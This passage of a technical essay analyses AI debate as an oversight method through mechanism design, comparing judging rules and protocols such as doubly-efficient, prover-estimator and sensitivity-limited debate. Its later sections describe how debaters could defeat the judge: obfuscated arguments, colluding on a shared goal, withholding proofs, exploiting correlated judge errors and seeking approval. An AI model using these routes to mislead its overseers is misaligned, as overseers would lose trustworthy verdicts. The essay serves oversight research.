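A strong joker helps the wrong side in the 6% of cases, and a weak joker helps it in the 4%. If the judge tosses a coin whenever a joker meets one of the other three, the wrong side wins half the time in both groups, so the overall error is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.05. Every deterministic rule has an error of at least 0.056.

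In a related example, the joker appears in 10% of cases, always in the hands of the side that should lose. The best rule again errs at most 5% of the time, but any rule that has an equilibrium in which neither debater randomises errs at least 10% of the time. Debaters with dominant strategies never need to randomise, so requiring dominant strategies at least doubles the error in this example.

All these results assume that the judge can commit to any table of verdicts. This is difficult in a debate over several rounds. Such a debate fits the model if each submission is a complete plan for replying to the opponent, but the judge sees only the replies that the debaters make. Suppose debater 1 moves left and debater 2 then moves left. Debater 2 may have planned to move left regardless, or to copy debater 1. The judge cannot tell these plans apart and so cannot follow a table that gives them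 different verdicts. Heckett and Conitzer leave open whether their error bounds still hold under this restriction.

A politician may not be tempted to break the ranking rule. In one version, each economist cites one case from a single published ranking of the 200 periods. If both cite their highest-ranked case, the side whose case ranks higher is always at least as likely to be the side with 32. A politician who considered only the ranks would therefore want to follow the rule without being bound to it, though one who found the lower-ranked case more moving might not.

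### Why "report everything truthfully" is the wrong test

Economists usually simplify the search for good rules with the revelation principle. Under this principle, anything a rule achieves in equilibrium can also be achieved by a second rule that asks participants to report everything they know and gives them no reason to lie. The designer of the second rule promises to play the strategy each participant would have used under the first. If the principle holds, a designer needs to consider only rules that reward full and truthful reports.

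Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied participants whose possible messages depend on the truth, and characterised when the revelation principle still holds. For an example of how it can fail, suppose a debater's case is weak, fair or strong. The debater wants to win regardless, while the judge wants fair and strong cases to win. The debater reports the case's grade, and the judge can catch an exaggeration of two grades but not of one.

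- If the judge rewards truthful reports, a debater who reports "fair" must win. A debater with a weak case then reports "fair" and wins too.
- If only a report of "strong" wins, a debater with a fair case exaggerates by one grade and wins. A debater with a weak case cannot reach "strong" without being caught, and loses.

The second rule always gives the right verdict because some debaters lie. A checker who rejected every rule that leads debaters to lie would reject this one and be left with rules that sometimes give the wrong verdict.

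Green and Laffont's nested range condition requires exaggeration to be transitive. If a weak case can pass for a fair one, and a fair one for a strong one, then a weak case must also be able to pass for a strong one. The example violates this condition because the judge catches a two-grade exaggeration.

In the economists' debate, a full report is impossible because an economist with 32 cases can show only four, and the judge can't check a claim to have 28 more. The ranking rule calls for each economist's highest-ranked submission, which need not be representative or especially relevant. The suitable test for such rules is how often the verdict is wrong when the debaters play to win. Heckett and Conitzer add that a computer can usually find the best rule easily where the revelation principle holds, but that this tends to be hard where the principle fails.

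### Arguments a debater would rather hide

Researchers in formal argumentation have studied whether debaters will submit all their arguments. They represent a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which arguments defeat which others. Rahwan and Larson brought mechanism design to this field in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (2008). They treated each participant's arguments as private information and assumed that participants could hide arguments but not invent them. In this field, a rule is strategy-proof if submitting all one's arguments is a dominant strategy.

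Under the "grounded" rule, the judge first accepts every argument that nothing defeats. The judge then rejects every argument that an accepted one defeats, and accepts every argument whose defeaters have all been rejected. The judge repeats these last two steps until nothing changes.

Under this rule, a debater can gain by hiding an argument. Suppose debater 1 wants argument a to stand and also holds argument c. Debater 2 has submitted b and d. Argument b defeats a, d defeats b, and c defeats d.

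- If debater 1 submits both its arguments, c stands and d falls. Nothing is left to defeat b, so b stands and a falls.
- If debater 1 hides c, then d stands, b falls and a stands.

Hiding c helps the debater because c harms a through a chain of other arguments. A debater would lose nothing by submitting all its arguments if none of them could harm the one it cares about, directly or through such a chain.

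Rahwan and Larson's 2008 paper gave a condition under which the grounded rule is strategy-proof for participants who each want as many of their own arguments as possible to stand. That goal does not suit a debater who cares about one verdict. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé later covered participants who each care about a single "focal" argument in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, which also gave the first analysis of participants who can also lie about their arguments. Pan, Larson and Rahwan studied strategy-proofness under another standard way of deciding which arguments stand in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*.

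Heckett and Conitzer point out that problems in this field specify which arguments defeat which, but in their setup the judge decides this. Under the ranking rule, one set of four cases defeats another only because of the order the judge chose, and this freedom lets the judge measure how much evidence each side has.

### What a debater's choice of reply reveals

The judge can also learn from what a debater fails to submit. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, worked out the best rules for a judge who has time for only two arguments. In their model, five independent facts each favour debater 1 or debater 2, and the debater favoured by at least three should win. Both debaters know all five facts, but each can reveal only facts in its own favour, and neither can lie. Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of the 2⁵ = 32 possible states lead to a wrong verdict.

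| Format | A best rule | Wrong states out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Debater 1 reveals two facts | Debater 1 wins if both come from facts 1, 2 and 3, or if they are facts 4 and 5 | 4 (12.5%) |
| Both reveal one fact at the same time | With the facts arranged in a circle, debater 2 wins if its fact is next to debater 1's | 5 (15.6%) |
| Debater 1 reveals one fact and debater 2 replies with one | The rule below | 3 (9.4%) |

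A judge who ignored the debaters would be wrong in 16 states. A judge who let debater 1 win by revealing any two facts would be wrong in 10. If debater 1 could reveal three facts, the judge would never be wrong.

In the best rule for a debate with a reply, only certain replies defeat each opening:

| Debater 1 reveals | Debater 2 wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
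| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

If debater 1 holds facts 1 and 2, it can open with fact 1 and win, because debater 2 cannot reply with fact 2. The same reasoning, applied to each row, shows that debater 1 wins whenever it holds every fact in one of these five sets: {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {2, 3, 5}, {2, 4, 5} or {1, 4, 5}. Debater 1 can hold exactly three facts in ten ways, and it should win in all of them. It wins in nine but wrongly loses when it holds {1, 3, 5}. It also wrongly wins when it holds only {1, 2} or only {3, 4}.

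Every rule with one opening and one reply makes at least three mistakes. There are five openings, so there are at most five winning sets. A winning set of three facts covers one of the ten ways to hold three. A winning pair covers three of them, but adds a mistake when debater 1 holds only that pair. With two pairs and three sets of three, debater 1 wins in at most nine of the ten cases, so the remaining case and the two pairs cause at least three mistakes in total. Using fewer pairs leaves more cases uncovered, and three or more pairs cause at least three mistakes by themselves. A winning set of one fact would cause five.

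Facts 1 and 3 are equally important, yet under the best rule neither defeats the other as a reply. When debater 1 opens with fact 1, the reply that would defeat it is fact 2. If debater 2 replies with fact 3 instead, he in effect admits that fact 2 favours debater 1, so the judge learns about two facts from one reply.

People seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students in Tel Aviv to imagine arguing over which of two television channels is better. An expert has written a report for each weekday, and the opponent cites Tuesday's. The student can reply with Wednesday's report or Thursday's, both of which favour the student's side. About 69% thought Wednesday's was the better reply, although the two reports contain equally good information.

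The judge does not strictly need commitment here, because if the debaters play as the best rule leads them to, following the rule is also the judge's best response to what it sees. But without commitment, the three could settle on other equilibria. In a particularly natural one, each debater raises the lowest-numbered fact that helps it, and the judge draws conclusions from the facts they skip. The judge then gives the wrong verdict in seven states.

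The judge must also be able to explain the rule. Glazer and Rubinstein's example has five cities, two in the Far East and three elsewhere. If the rule may mention only whether a city is in the Far East, the best rule with a reply makes seven mistakes. The one-speaker rule "cite two cities from the same group" meets this restriction and makes only four. A debate with a reply is therefore better only if the judge can state a complicated rule clearly.

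Changing what the debaters submit eliminates the mistakes. Debater 1 names three facts that it claims are in its favour, and debater 2 wins only if it shows that one of them is not. Debater 2 can't do this if all three claims are true, but if debater 1 has fewer than three facts in its favour, at least one claim is false and debater 2 can expose it. The judge checks at most one fact. Protocols that break a claim into sub-claims use the same principle on a much larger scale.

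### Debates that end too soon

Kovařík and Carey studied a judge who draws no conclusions from what the debaters leave out. In their "feature debate", the answer to a question depends on some features of the world, which debaters can reveal but not misstate. Each debater reveals one feature per round for N rounds. The judge starts with correct probabilities and updates them on each revealed feature as if nobody had selected it strategically. The reward depends on whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief.

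If the question depends on at most N features, optimal play leads to the true answer, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone. With N + 1 relevant features, this guarantee disappears. The error, measured as the distance between the winning answer and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1, can be 1 in the worst case and can average ½. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble:

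- In an unfair question, one side needs more evidence than the other. Suppose the answer is yes only if all of several features are present, and they all are. The honest side has to reveal every one, while its opponent only has to talk about something else.
- In an unstable question, the last feature can reverse the answer. If the question is whether an odd number of features are present, and each is present with probability ½, the judge's belief stays at ½ until every feature is out.
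- A distracting question lets a debater raise an apparent problem that takes the opponent a round or more to explain away. A debater with enough of these can use up the time.

The first two failures result as much from the judge's rule as from the shortage of time. For a question whose answer is yes only if every feature is present, the judge could announce that the answer is yes unless the "no" side reveals a missing feature. If one were missing, that side would reveal it, so one submission is enough however many features matter. For the odd-or-even question, the judge could tell each debater which features to reveal and treat refusal as a loss. A debater whose side is right would comply and win, and the judge could check up to 2N features in N rounds. Both remedies require a judge who can commit to a rule about what the debaters must submit, rather than updating on whatever they choose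 to show.

Short debates are less risky when each piece of evidence bears on the question independently. The pieces then multiply the odds, and each debater does best to present its strongest ones. A short debate still favours the side whose evidence lies in a few strong pieces. Suppose the odds start even, answer A has one piece of evidence that multiplies the odds in its favour by 16, and answer B has three that each multiply the odds in its favour by 4. After one round, the odds are 16 to 4, and the judge gives A a probability of 80%. After two rounds, the odds are even. After three, they are 16 to 64, and A's probability is 20%. If the debaters present their strongest evidence first, the judge can put an upper bound on how much later rounds could change the odds, because each side's remaining pieces are no stronger than the last one it presented. The judge can then stop early once the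 side that is behind can no longer catch up.

Kovařík and Carey also suggest a check that does not require knowing the true answer: running the same debate twice with the speaking order reversed. In a feature debate, speaking last never hurts a debater and may help. If the judge's final beliefs differ between the two orders, the error in at least one of them must be at least half the difference. A large difference is therefore a sign that the verdict is unreliable. A small difference is much weaker evidence that the verdict is reliable, because the judge can reach the same wrong answer in both orders, as in the unfair question above.

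## Debate protocols in which honesty is the best strategy

The judge in the five-fact debate made no mistakes once debater 2 could win by exposing one false claim. Protocols for AI debate apply this idea to claims that rest on thousands of steps. One debater, Alice, gives and defends an answer, and the other, Bob, disputes it. They narrow the dispute to one small sub-claim, which the judge checks to decide who wins.

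*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. Alice submits a large change to a program. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. Bob disputes one step, saying that a shared library it calls doesn't behave as Alice claims. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge looks up the version and doesn't read the rest of the code.

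The debaters' rewards are still exactly opposed, but the copying argument no longer applies, because the result of the check depends on the truth. Alice passes the final check on every line of attack if her code is right. If it is wrong, at least one line leads to a check that she fails, and Bob wins if he can find that line. The protocols below differ mainly in how they deal with the possibility that he can't.

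### Writing out the whole argument

The original debate proposal relied on an honest debater who could work through exponentially many steps, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out. Their own protocols, which they published at a conference in 2024, keep the honest side's work close to what solving the problem takes. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The simplest version has three steps:

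1. Alice writes out every step of the reasoning behind her answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks whether that step follows from the earlier steps it uses. Alice wins if it does, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

If the answer is right, Alice can write out the correct steps and pass any check. If the answer is wrong, at least one step is wrong, and Bob can find that step by doing the reasoning himself. The honest side therefore always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

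In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate that, if the debaters have unlimited ability, the judge can decide a debate about a computation of s steps, each combining two earlier values, after reading only log₂(s) + 3 bits. Of these, log₂(s) bits give the location Bob names, one gives Alice's value there, and two give the values it depends on. For a computation of about a million steps, the total is 23 bits.

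People don't always judge the same question the same way, so another version of doubly-efficient debate allows for random judgments. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The plan is to collect the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse what remains. One round might go as follows:

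1. Alice works through the plan and shows the text behind each decision. For one study, she states a probability of 3/4 that a human rater would find a clear flaw, and she leaves the study out.
2. Bob thinks raters would rarely find a flaw there, so he stops the debate at that point.
3. The judge sends this one question to human raters. If the share who find the flaw is close enough to 3/4, Alice wins. If only 30% find it, Bob wins.

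The formal protocol settles each uncertain step by a random draw that follows Alice's stated probability. Both debaters contribute to the draw, so neither can rig it.

Here the side defending the correct answer wins at least 60% of the time whatever its opponent does, and the judge can raise that figure by repeating the debate and taking the majority result. The answer must not be too sensitive to the judgments. If changing the probabilities of all the judgments by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ, the number of judgments needed grows with K² and not with the length of the argument. Even when K is 1, the published protocol calls for about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment. A tighter proof might need far fewer, but the theorem is about how the number grows and gives little indication of how many samples a real debate would need.

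The main burden falls on the debaters. In the software example, Alice would have to document in advance why every piece of the code works, with an answer to every plausible objection.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Alice could save this work by giving details only where Bob asks for them. But that lets a liar hide a flaw, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice says that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that she is wrong. Alice divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. To find the false claim, Bob would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If he guesses, he will almost certainly pick an interval for which Alice's claim is true, and lose.

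Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first circulated in 2025, asks Bob for probabilities instead of the location of the flaw:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each combination of answers to the sub-claims. These imply a new probability for the original claim. Alice gains if it differs from his earlier one in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
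4. Alice picks a sub-claim to pursue, and the process repeats with higher stakes. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's new estimate.

Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pursue a true one, and she gains little because his estimate for it is off by only ten percentage points.

An honest Alice can secure a certain average reward against any Bob if she can answer all her sub-claims and small changes in their probabilities don't change the conclusion much. For every strategy of Alice's, Bob also has a reply that limits her average reward to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Lying therefore lowers her average reward if Bob finds that reply.

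However, the reply may differ for each strategy, and the proof doesn't give a trainer a way to find it. The proof repeatedly adjusts Bob's probabilities until Alice can no longer distinguish them from the truth, but each adjustment uses the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can run this procedure. Their bound on Bob's work also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per split. With ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion.

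Under the theorem's conditions, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in every Stackelberg equilibrium, where she commits to a strategy first and the other player gives its best reply. The guarantee holds on average over questions, so she may still profit from lying on a particular one. The July 2026 revision also corrects an error in the original main theorem, caused by the paper's definition of stability.

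### Limiting how much depends on one sub-claim

Three of the people who found that error then designed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets Bob reject an argument that depends too heavily on a few sub-claims.

Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 sub-claims are false. Even if Bob knows nothing about the papers, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least about a 26% chance of finding a false one. If Alice had said that 50 papers support the assumption, one mistake could reverse the conclusion, and Bob's chance might be only 2%.

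Fractional block sensitivity extends this reasoning to any rule for combining sub-claims. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims whose answers, if all reversed, would reverse the conclusion. Give every sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight:

sensitivity = minimum of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, where the weights in every sensitive block sum to at least 1

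When Alice says 66 papers support the assumption, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them. The best choice is to give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, which totals 66/17, or about 3.9.

| Papers Alice says support the claim, out of 99 | Fewest that must be false if her conclusion is wrong | Sensitivity | Bob's lowest chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
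| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

If the conclusion needed all 99 sub-claims to be true, as in a proof with 99 steps, the sensitivity would be 99.

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the rule for combining sub-claims, the number of levels d and a limit ρ on the sensitivity. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question.
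2. She splits the current claim into sub-claims and answers each of them. If those answers don't lead to the answer she has already given, she loses.
3. Bob calculates the sensitivity at her answers. If it exceeds ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. This becomes the current claim, and Alice has to defend the answer she gave to it.
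5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have gone down d levels. A human then judges the last sub-claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong. Correcting all her wrong answers to the sub-claims would correct the conclusion, so the sub-claims she got wrong form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, and the weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks one she got wrong with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he reaches a false answer at the bottom with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

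With a limit of ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels, the probability that one run catches a wrong answer is 1/64. After 191 runs, Bob has at least a 95% chance of having caught it. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, a full search would have to check 99³ = 970,299 final sub-claims. In general, about ρᵈ log n runs make the chance of missing a wrong answer very small, where n is the length of the question.

The protocol treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that the debaters and judge can ask for judgments but can't inspect how people reach them. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol under this assumption can do much better. Even a checker who sees the full tree of sub-claims and has an honest Bob to help needs a number of judgments proportional to ρᵈ, if every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final questions are all different. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires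 relaxing the black-box assumption, but they doubt that the known techniques for doing so could work on people, since those would amount to reading the code of human judgment.

This lower bound counts both the judgments Bob has to predict and those the judge makes. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same dispute with one human judgment, but the debaters would have to work through the full tree.

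| | Doubly-efficient debate, fixed judgments | Prover-estimator debate | Sensitivity-limited debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest Alice | Always wins | Secures a certain average reward | Always wins |
| Bob, when Alice's answer is wrong | Always wins by honest checking | Has some good reply, which may depend on her strategy | Almost always wins after enough runs |
| Guarantee covers | Each question | The average over questions | Each question |
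| Argument Alice needs | One she can write out in full | One with low sensitivity | One with low sensitivity |
| Main cost | Debaters work through every step | Bob's work grows exponentially with the sub-claims per split | About ρᵈ log n runs, each ending in a human judgment |

### How far honesty is dominant

Li and colleagues say that honest and correct play is a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is exactly true for Alice if she has a low-sensitivity argument and can answer all its sub-claims, because she then wins every run and no other strategy can do better.

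For Bob, picking a sub-claim at random is only approximately the best strategy, and only when Alice's main answer is wrong. In a single run, he would do better to choose a sub-claim he knew was false. After enough runs, picking at random wins almost every time, so he would gain almost nothing by choosing deliberately. If Alice's main answer is right but she has made a mistake further down, the theorem gives no guarantee about Bob's strategy, and he would again do better to go straight to a mistake he had noticed.

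Even so, this guarantee is very useful to a trainer, because an honest debater doesn't need to predict its opponent. In prover-estimator debate, a Bob who replies well to the current Alice may reply badly once Alice is updated, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. In sensitivity-limited debate, Bob's procedure stays the same however Alice changes. It also requires only knowledge that the judge already has, so the judge could replace Bob with an ordinary computer program from the start of training.

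At that point, the protocol is closer to a random audit of Alice than to an argument between two parties. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, drop the second debater. They object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful. Instead, a verifier spot-checks the work of a single system, which is possible if changing a small fraction ε of the human judgments could never change the answer. Li and colleagues show that this stability condition implies low sensitivity. One version of the spot-checking protocol needs a number of checks proportional to 1/ε. In both approaches, much of the protection against lying comes from the argument's stability.

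Dominance doesn't ensure that training will produce honesty, because it allows ties. Against a Bob who never finds a mistake, lying wins as often as honesty does. Even when Bob follows the protocol with a limit of 4 and three levels, a lying Alice may win up to 98.4% of single runs, compared with 100% for an honest one. A trainer could widen this gap by giving Alice a single reward per batch of runs, and only if she wins them all.

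### Mistakes by the judge and limits on the debaters

In the running example, suppose debater 1 plays Alice and has to argue for A even when B is correct. When A is correct, it has a suitable argument 90% of the time. The judge holds 191 runs and chooses A only if debater 1 wins them all. Then

error ≤ 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.085

This error rate is far below the 30% of a judge who ignores the debaters, but it assumes that every final check is correct. If the judge gets a random 1% of these checks wrong, an honest debater 1 with a suitable argument survives all 191 runs only 15% of the time. The error rate then rises above 50%, so the judge would do better to ignore the debaters and choose A.

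The judge could instead count how many runs debater 1 loses. An honest debater 1 would lose about 1% of them, and one whose answer is wrong would lose at least 2.5%. About 900 runs would be enough to tell the two apart with less than a 5% chance of a mistake either way. This works only if the judge's errors are independent. If the judge always gets a certain kind of question wrong, a liar can build an argument whose false sub-claims all lead to questions of that kind, and more runs won't help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether doubly-efficient debate can work when the judge is wrong about some questions.

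The protocols also assume capable debaters. Doubly-efficient debate needs debaters who can predict human judgments very accurately at every step. In the other two protocols, Alice must find an argument with low sensitivity and be able to answer every sub-claim in it. She may know the right answer and still lose because her only argument is a long proof in which every step matters. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical sub-claims and debating only the rest. All of these guarantees also assume that debaters pursue the reward they are given.

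### Agents who also care whether the judge is right

In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, Sornwanee (2026) studies a debate with no final check. The agents know the correct answer, and each proposes an answer after seeing the earlier proposals. If they all agree, the human accepts their answer. Otherwise, each agent presents one piece of evidence for its answer in every round, and the human chooses the answer with the highest score. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to the score of a false answer and 1 + λ to the score of the true one, so λ is positive if the truth is easier to support. The human ignores that the agents selected the evidence.

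Each agent mainly wants the human to pick it, and the human picks at random among the agents who gave the chosen answer. Each agent also gains a small amount ε if the human is right (if ε is negative, it prefers the human to be wrong). The agents' preferences over the verdict are not opposed, because they all have the same interest in whether the human is right and can share a win by giving the same answer.

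Sornwanee assumes the agents play a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so we can work backwards to find the result for two agents. Suppose λ is positive and the debate is long enough for the truth to win any disagreement.

- If the first agent tells the truth, the second gets half a win on average by agreeing and nothing by disagreeing, so it agrees.
- If the first agent lies, the second gets a full win by telling the truth and half a win by repeating the lie, so it tells the truth.
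- The first agent therefore expects half a win from telling the truth and nothing from lying, so it tells the truth.

These differences are much larger than ε, so the sign of ε doesn't matter. If λ is negative, a false answer wins any disagreement, and the same reasoning leads both agents to lie. The result for two agents therefore depends on the assumption that the truth is easier to support, which is close to Irving and colleagues' central claim about lying and refutation. The result also depends on the length of the debate. In the running example with λ = 0.1, when B is correct, it takes nine rounds to overcome the judge's initial 70% belief in A. In a shorter debate, both agents would say A.

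With three agents, the answer that two of them support wins, and λ is too small to change that. If the first two disagree, the third gets half a win whichever side it joins, so its preference ε decides. If ε is slightly negative, the third agent would join the false side. The second agent expects this and gives the false answer, and the first does the same, so all three agree on a falsehood and the human never sees a debate. If ε is slightly positive, all three tell the truth. A preference too small for the judge to notice can therefore determine whether the verdict is always right or always wrong.

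Even the two-agent result requires each agent to predict the other correctly. If λ is positive and ε is negative, a first agent that expected the second to copy its answer would do slightly better by lying.

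## Debaters whose preferences are private or change

A trainer who rewards debater 1 for verdict A knows the reward but cannot see what debater 1 has come to want. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) model the two separately in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. In their model, an agent maximises the sum of the reward, which the designer chooses, and its own payoff, which the designer doesn't know. Suppose debater 1 gets a reward of 1 for verdict A and its own payoff of 1.5 for a correct verdict. When A is correct, verdict A gives it both, so it wants to win the debate. When B is correct, verdict A gives it 1 and verdict B gives it 1.5, so it wants to lose.

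Bergemann and colleagues accept either of two readings of an AI system's preferences. The preferences can be taken literally, as whatever training has reinforced, or more cautiously, as only a compact description of choices stable enough to look like the pursuit of a goal. A judging rule works the same way under both readings. Bergemann and colleagues add that the preferences may depend on the prompt, so a system may have different preferences when told to defend A than when told to defend B.

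The opposition between two debaters can fail in at least five ways. A debater may lean towards the answer it believes, try to please the judge, share a goal with its opponent (often a copy of the same model), choose for itself which answer to defend, or change with further training. Language models show signs of the first two. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* that models tended to pick the side the judge seemed to favour, yet argued more persuasively for what they believed.

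A proof of strategy-proofness covers both ways a debater can rank verdicts A and B, so it still applies when a debater prefers a different verdict than expected, whatever the reason. It does not apply when the debater cares about something besides the verdict.

### A debater that sometimes prefers the truth

In the running example, where A is correct 70% of the time, suppose a debater whose assigned side is wrong has a 20% chance of preferring the correct verdict. The judge uses "A unless both say B", one of the six strategy-proof rules.

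- If A is correct, debater 1 wants A and says so. The verdict is A, which is right.
- If B is correct, debater 2 says B. Debater 1 also says B 20% of the time, and the verdict is then B. The rest of the time it says A, and the verdict is wrong.

error = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

Debater 1 never wants B when A is correct, so if it concedes by saying B, the judge knows that B is correct. This lowers the error from 30% to 24%. The copying argument doesn't apply because debater 1's goal now varies with the truth.

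No other way of using these reports does better. Whenever the debaters agree, they are right. When they disagree, A is correct with probability 0.56 / 0.80 = 70%, the same as before the debate, so the judge should choose A.

Debater 2's concessions don't reduce the error here, because the judge would have chosen A anyway. But if debater 2 conceded 70% of the time when its side was wrong, the rule "B unless both say A" would err only 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time. If a debater usually concedes when it is wrong, its insistence is good evidence for its side, and the judge should choose that side when the debaters disagree.

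All this assumes that the debaters know the answer. A debater that leans towards what it merely believes passes on its mistakes too. If both debaters hold the same belief, and it is wrong with probability w whichever answer is correct, the error under "A unless both say B" becomes

error = 0.7 × 0.2w + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2 × (1 − w)) = 0.24 + 0.2w

At w = 0.3 the error is back at 30%. The judge would be right 70% of the time by always choosing A, so the concessions help only if the debaters' beliefs are right more often than that.

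A judge who also has the test that is right 80% of the time can grant any verdict the debaters agree on and follow the test when they disagree. If the debaters know the answer, they disagree 80% of the time, and the test is wrong in 20% of those cases, so the error is 16%, compared with 20% for the test alone. This rule is also strategy-proof, because for any given test result it is one of the six rules.

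### Debaters that want the same verdict

Agreement is less reassuring if the debaters might share a goal. Suppose that with probability c both want B regardless of the truth, and that otherwise they behave as before. When they share the goal, both say B, and the judge errs whenever A is correct:

error = 0.7c + 0.24 × (1 − c)

This exceeds 30% once c is above about 13%, and the judge would then do better to ignore the debaters and always choose A.

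The rule "A unless both say B" remains strategy-proof throughout. Both debaters truthfully report that they want B, and neither could gain by saying anything else. Strategy-proofness therefore does not ensure accuracy.

How large a risk of a shared goal the judge can tolerate depends on how often debater 1 concedes when it is wrong and the debaters do not share the goal:

| Debater 1 concedes when wrong | Error with no shared goal | Highest c at which listening still helps |
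|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.5% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 27% | 7% |
| 20% | 24% | 13% |
| 50% | 15% | 27% |
| 100% | 0% | 43% |

A shared wish for A would be much less harmful. The error would be 0.3c + 0.24 × (1 − c), which never exceeds 30%, because the debaters would only be asking for the verdict the judge gives by default.

The judge can't tell which situation it is in by counting agreements. With a concession rate of 20% and c at 13%, both debaters say B in about 18% of debates. The same would happen if they shared no goal and debater 1 conceded 60% of the time. The judge's error would be 30% in the first case and 12% in the second. The judge can tell the two apart only if it knows the answer in some debates or knows independently how often debater 1 concedes.

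The judge with a test faces the same problem. If it runs the test only when the debaters disagree, its error is 0.7c + 0.16 × (1 − c). When c is above about 7%, the judge does better by running the test every time and ignoring what the debaters say.

Rules that rely on evidence can fail in a different way, when a debater withholds its proof. Under "B if debater 2 shows a proof, otherwise A", debater 2 will do this if it secretly wants A. If it withholds an available proof with probability s, the error rises from 0.12 to 0.12 + 0.18s. Showing the proof is still the best choice for a debater that wants B, but the judge can't be sure that debater 2 wants B.

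Protocols that break an argument into steps depend heavily on who looks for the flaw. In doubly-efficient debate, if Bob wants Alice to win, he can dispute a step he knows to be right, and the guarantee against wrong answers no longer holds. The sensitivity-limited protocol is safer in this respect because a program with no preference about the outcome can take Bob's place.

### Debaters that care about what they say

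A debater that wants to please the judge might want the verdict the judge expects. This preference is a ranking of A and B like any other, so the proof covers it. But if the debater instead wants the judge to approve of its statement, it can gain by misreporting.

Suppose the debaters are those from the concession example, with c at zero. Debater 2 values verdict B at 1, but it also gains x from saying A, the answer the judge thinks more likely. If B is correct, debater 2's report matters only when debater 1 concedes, which happens 20% of the time, so saying B is worth 0.2 to debater 2 on average. If x is more than 0.2, debater 2 says A. Debater 1's concessions then have no effect, the verdict is always A, and the error returns to 30%.

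A fairly weak wish to please can outweigh a strong preference about the verdict. Under "A unless both say B", debater 2's report doesn't affect the verdict when debater 1 says A, so even a small concern about the statement itself decides what debater 2 says.

The proof of strategy-proofness does not apply if the debaters choose their answers, as in the original 2018 proposal. Suppose each debater can say A or B and wins if the verdict matches its answer. It then has no ranking of A and B to report, because it can win with either verdict. Under "A unless both say B", a debater that says A always wins, but one that says B wins only if the other also says B. Both therefore say A, and the judge errs 30% of the time.

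A judge could avoid this by assigning the sides, or by asking which verdict each debater wants before any reward depends on the answer. Neither precaution covers everything a debater might want. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) observe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters may have other objectives even when they play honestly and the verdict is correct.

### Debaters that change with training

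The proof covers both rankings, so a designer doesn't have to repeat it each time training changes a debater, but does have to recalculate the accuracy. If c rises from 5% to 20% while the concession rate stays at 20%, the error increases from 26% to 33%. If training for victory removes the concessions, the error is at least 30% even with no shared goal.

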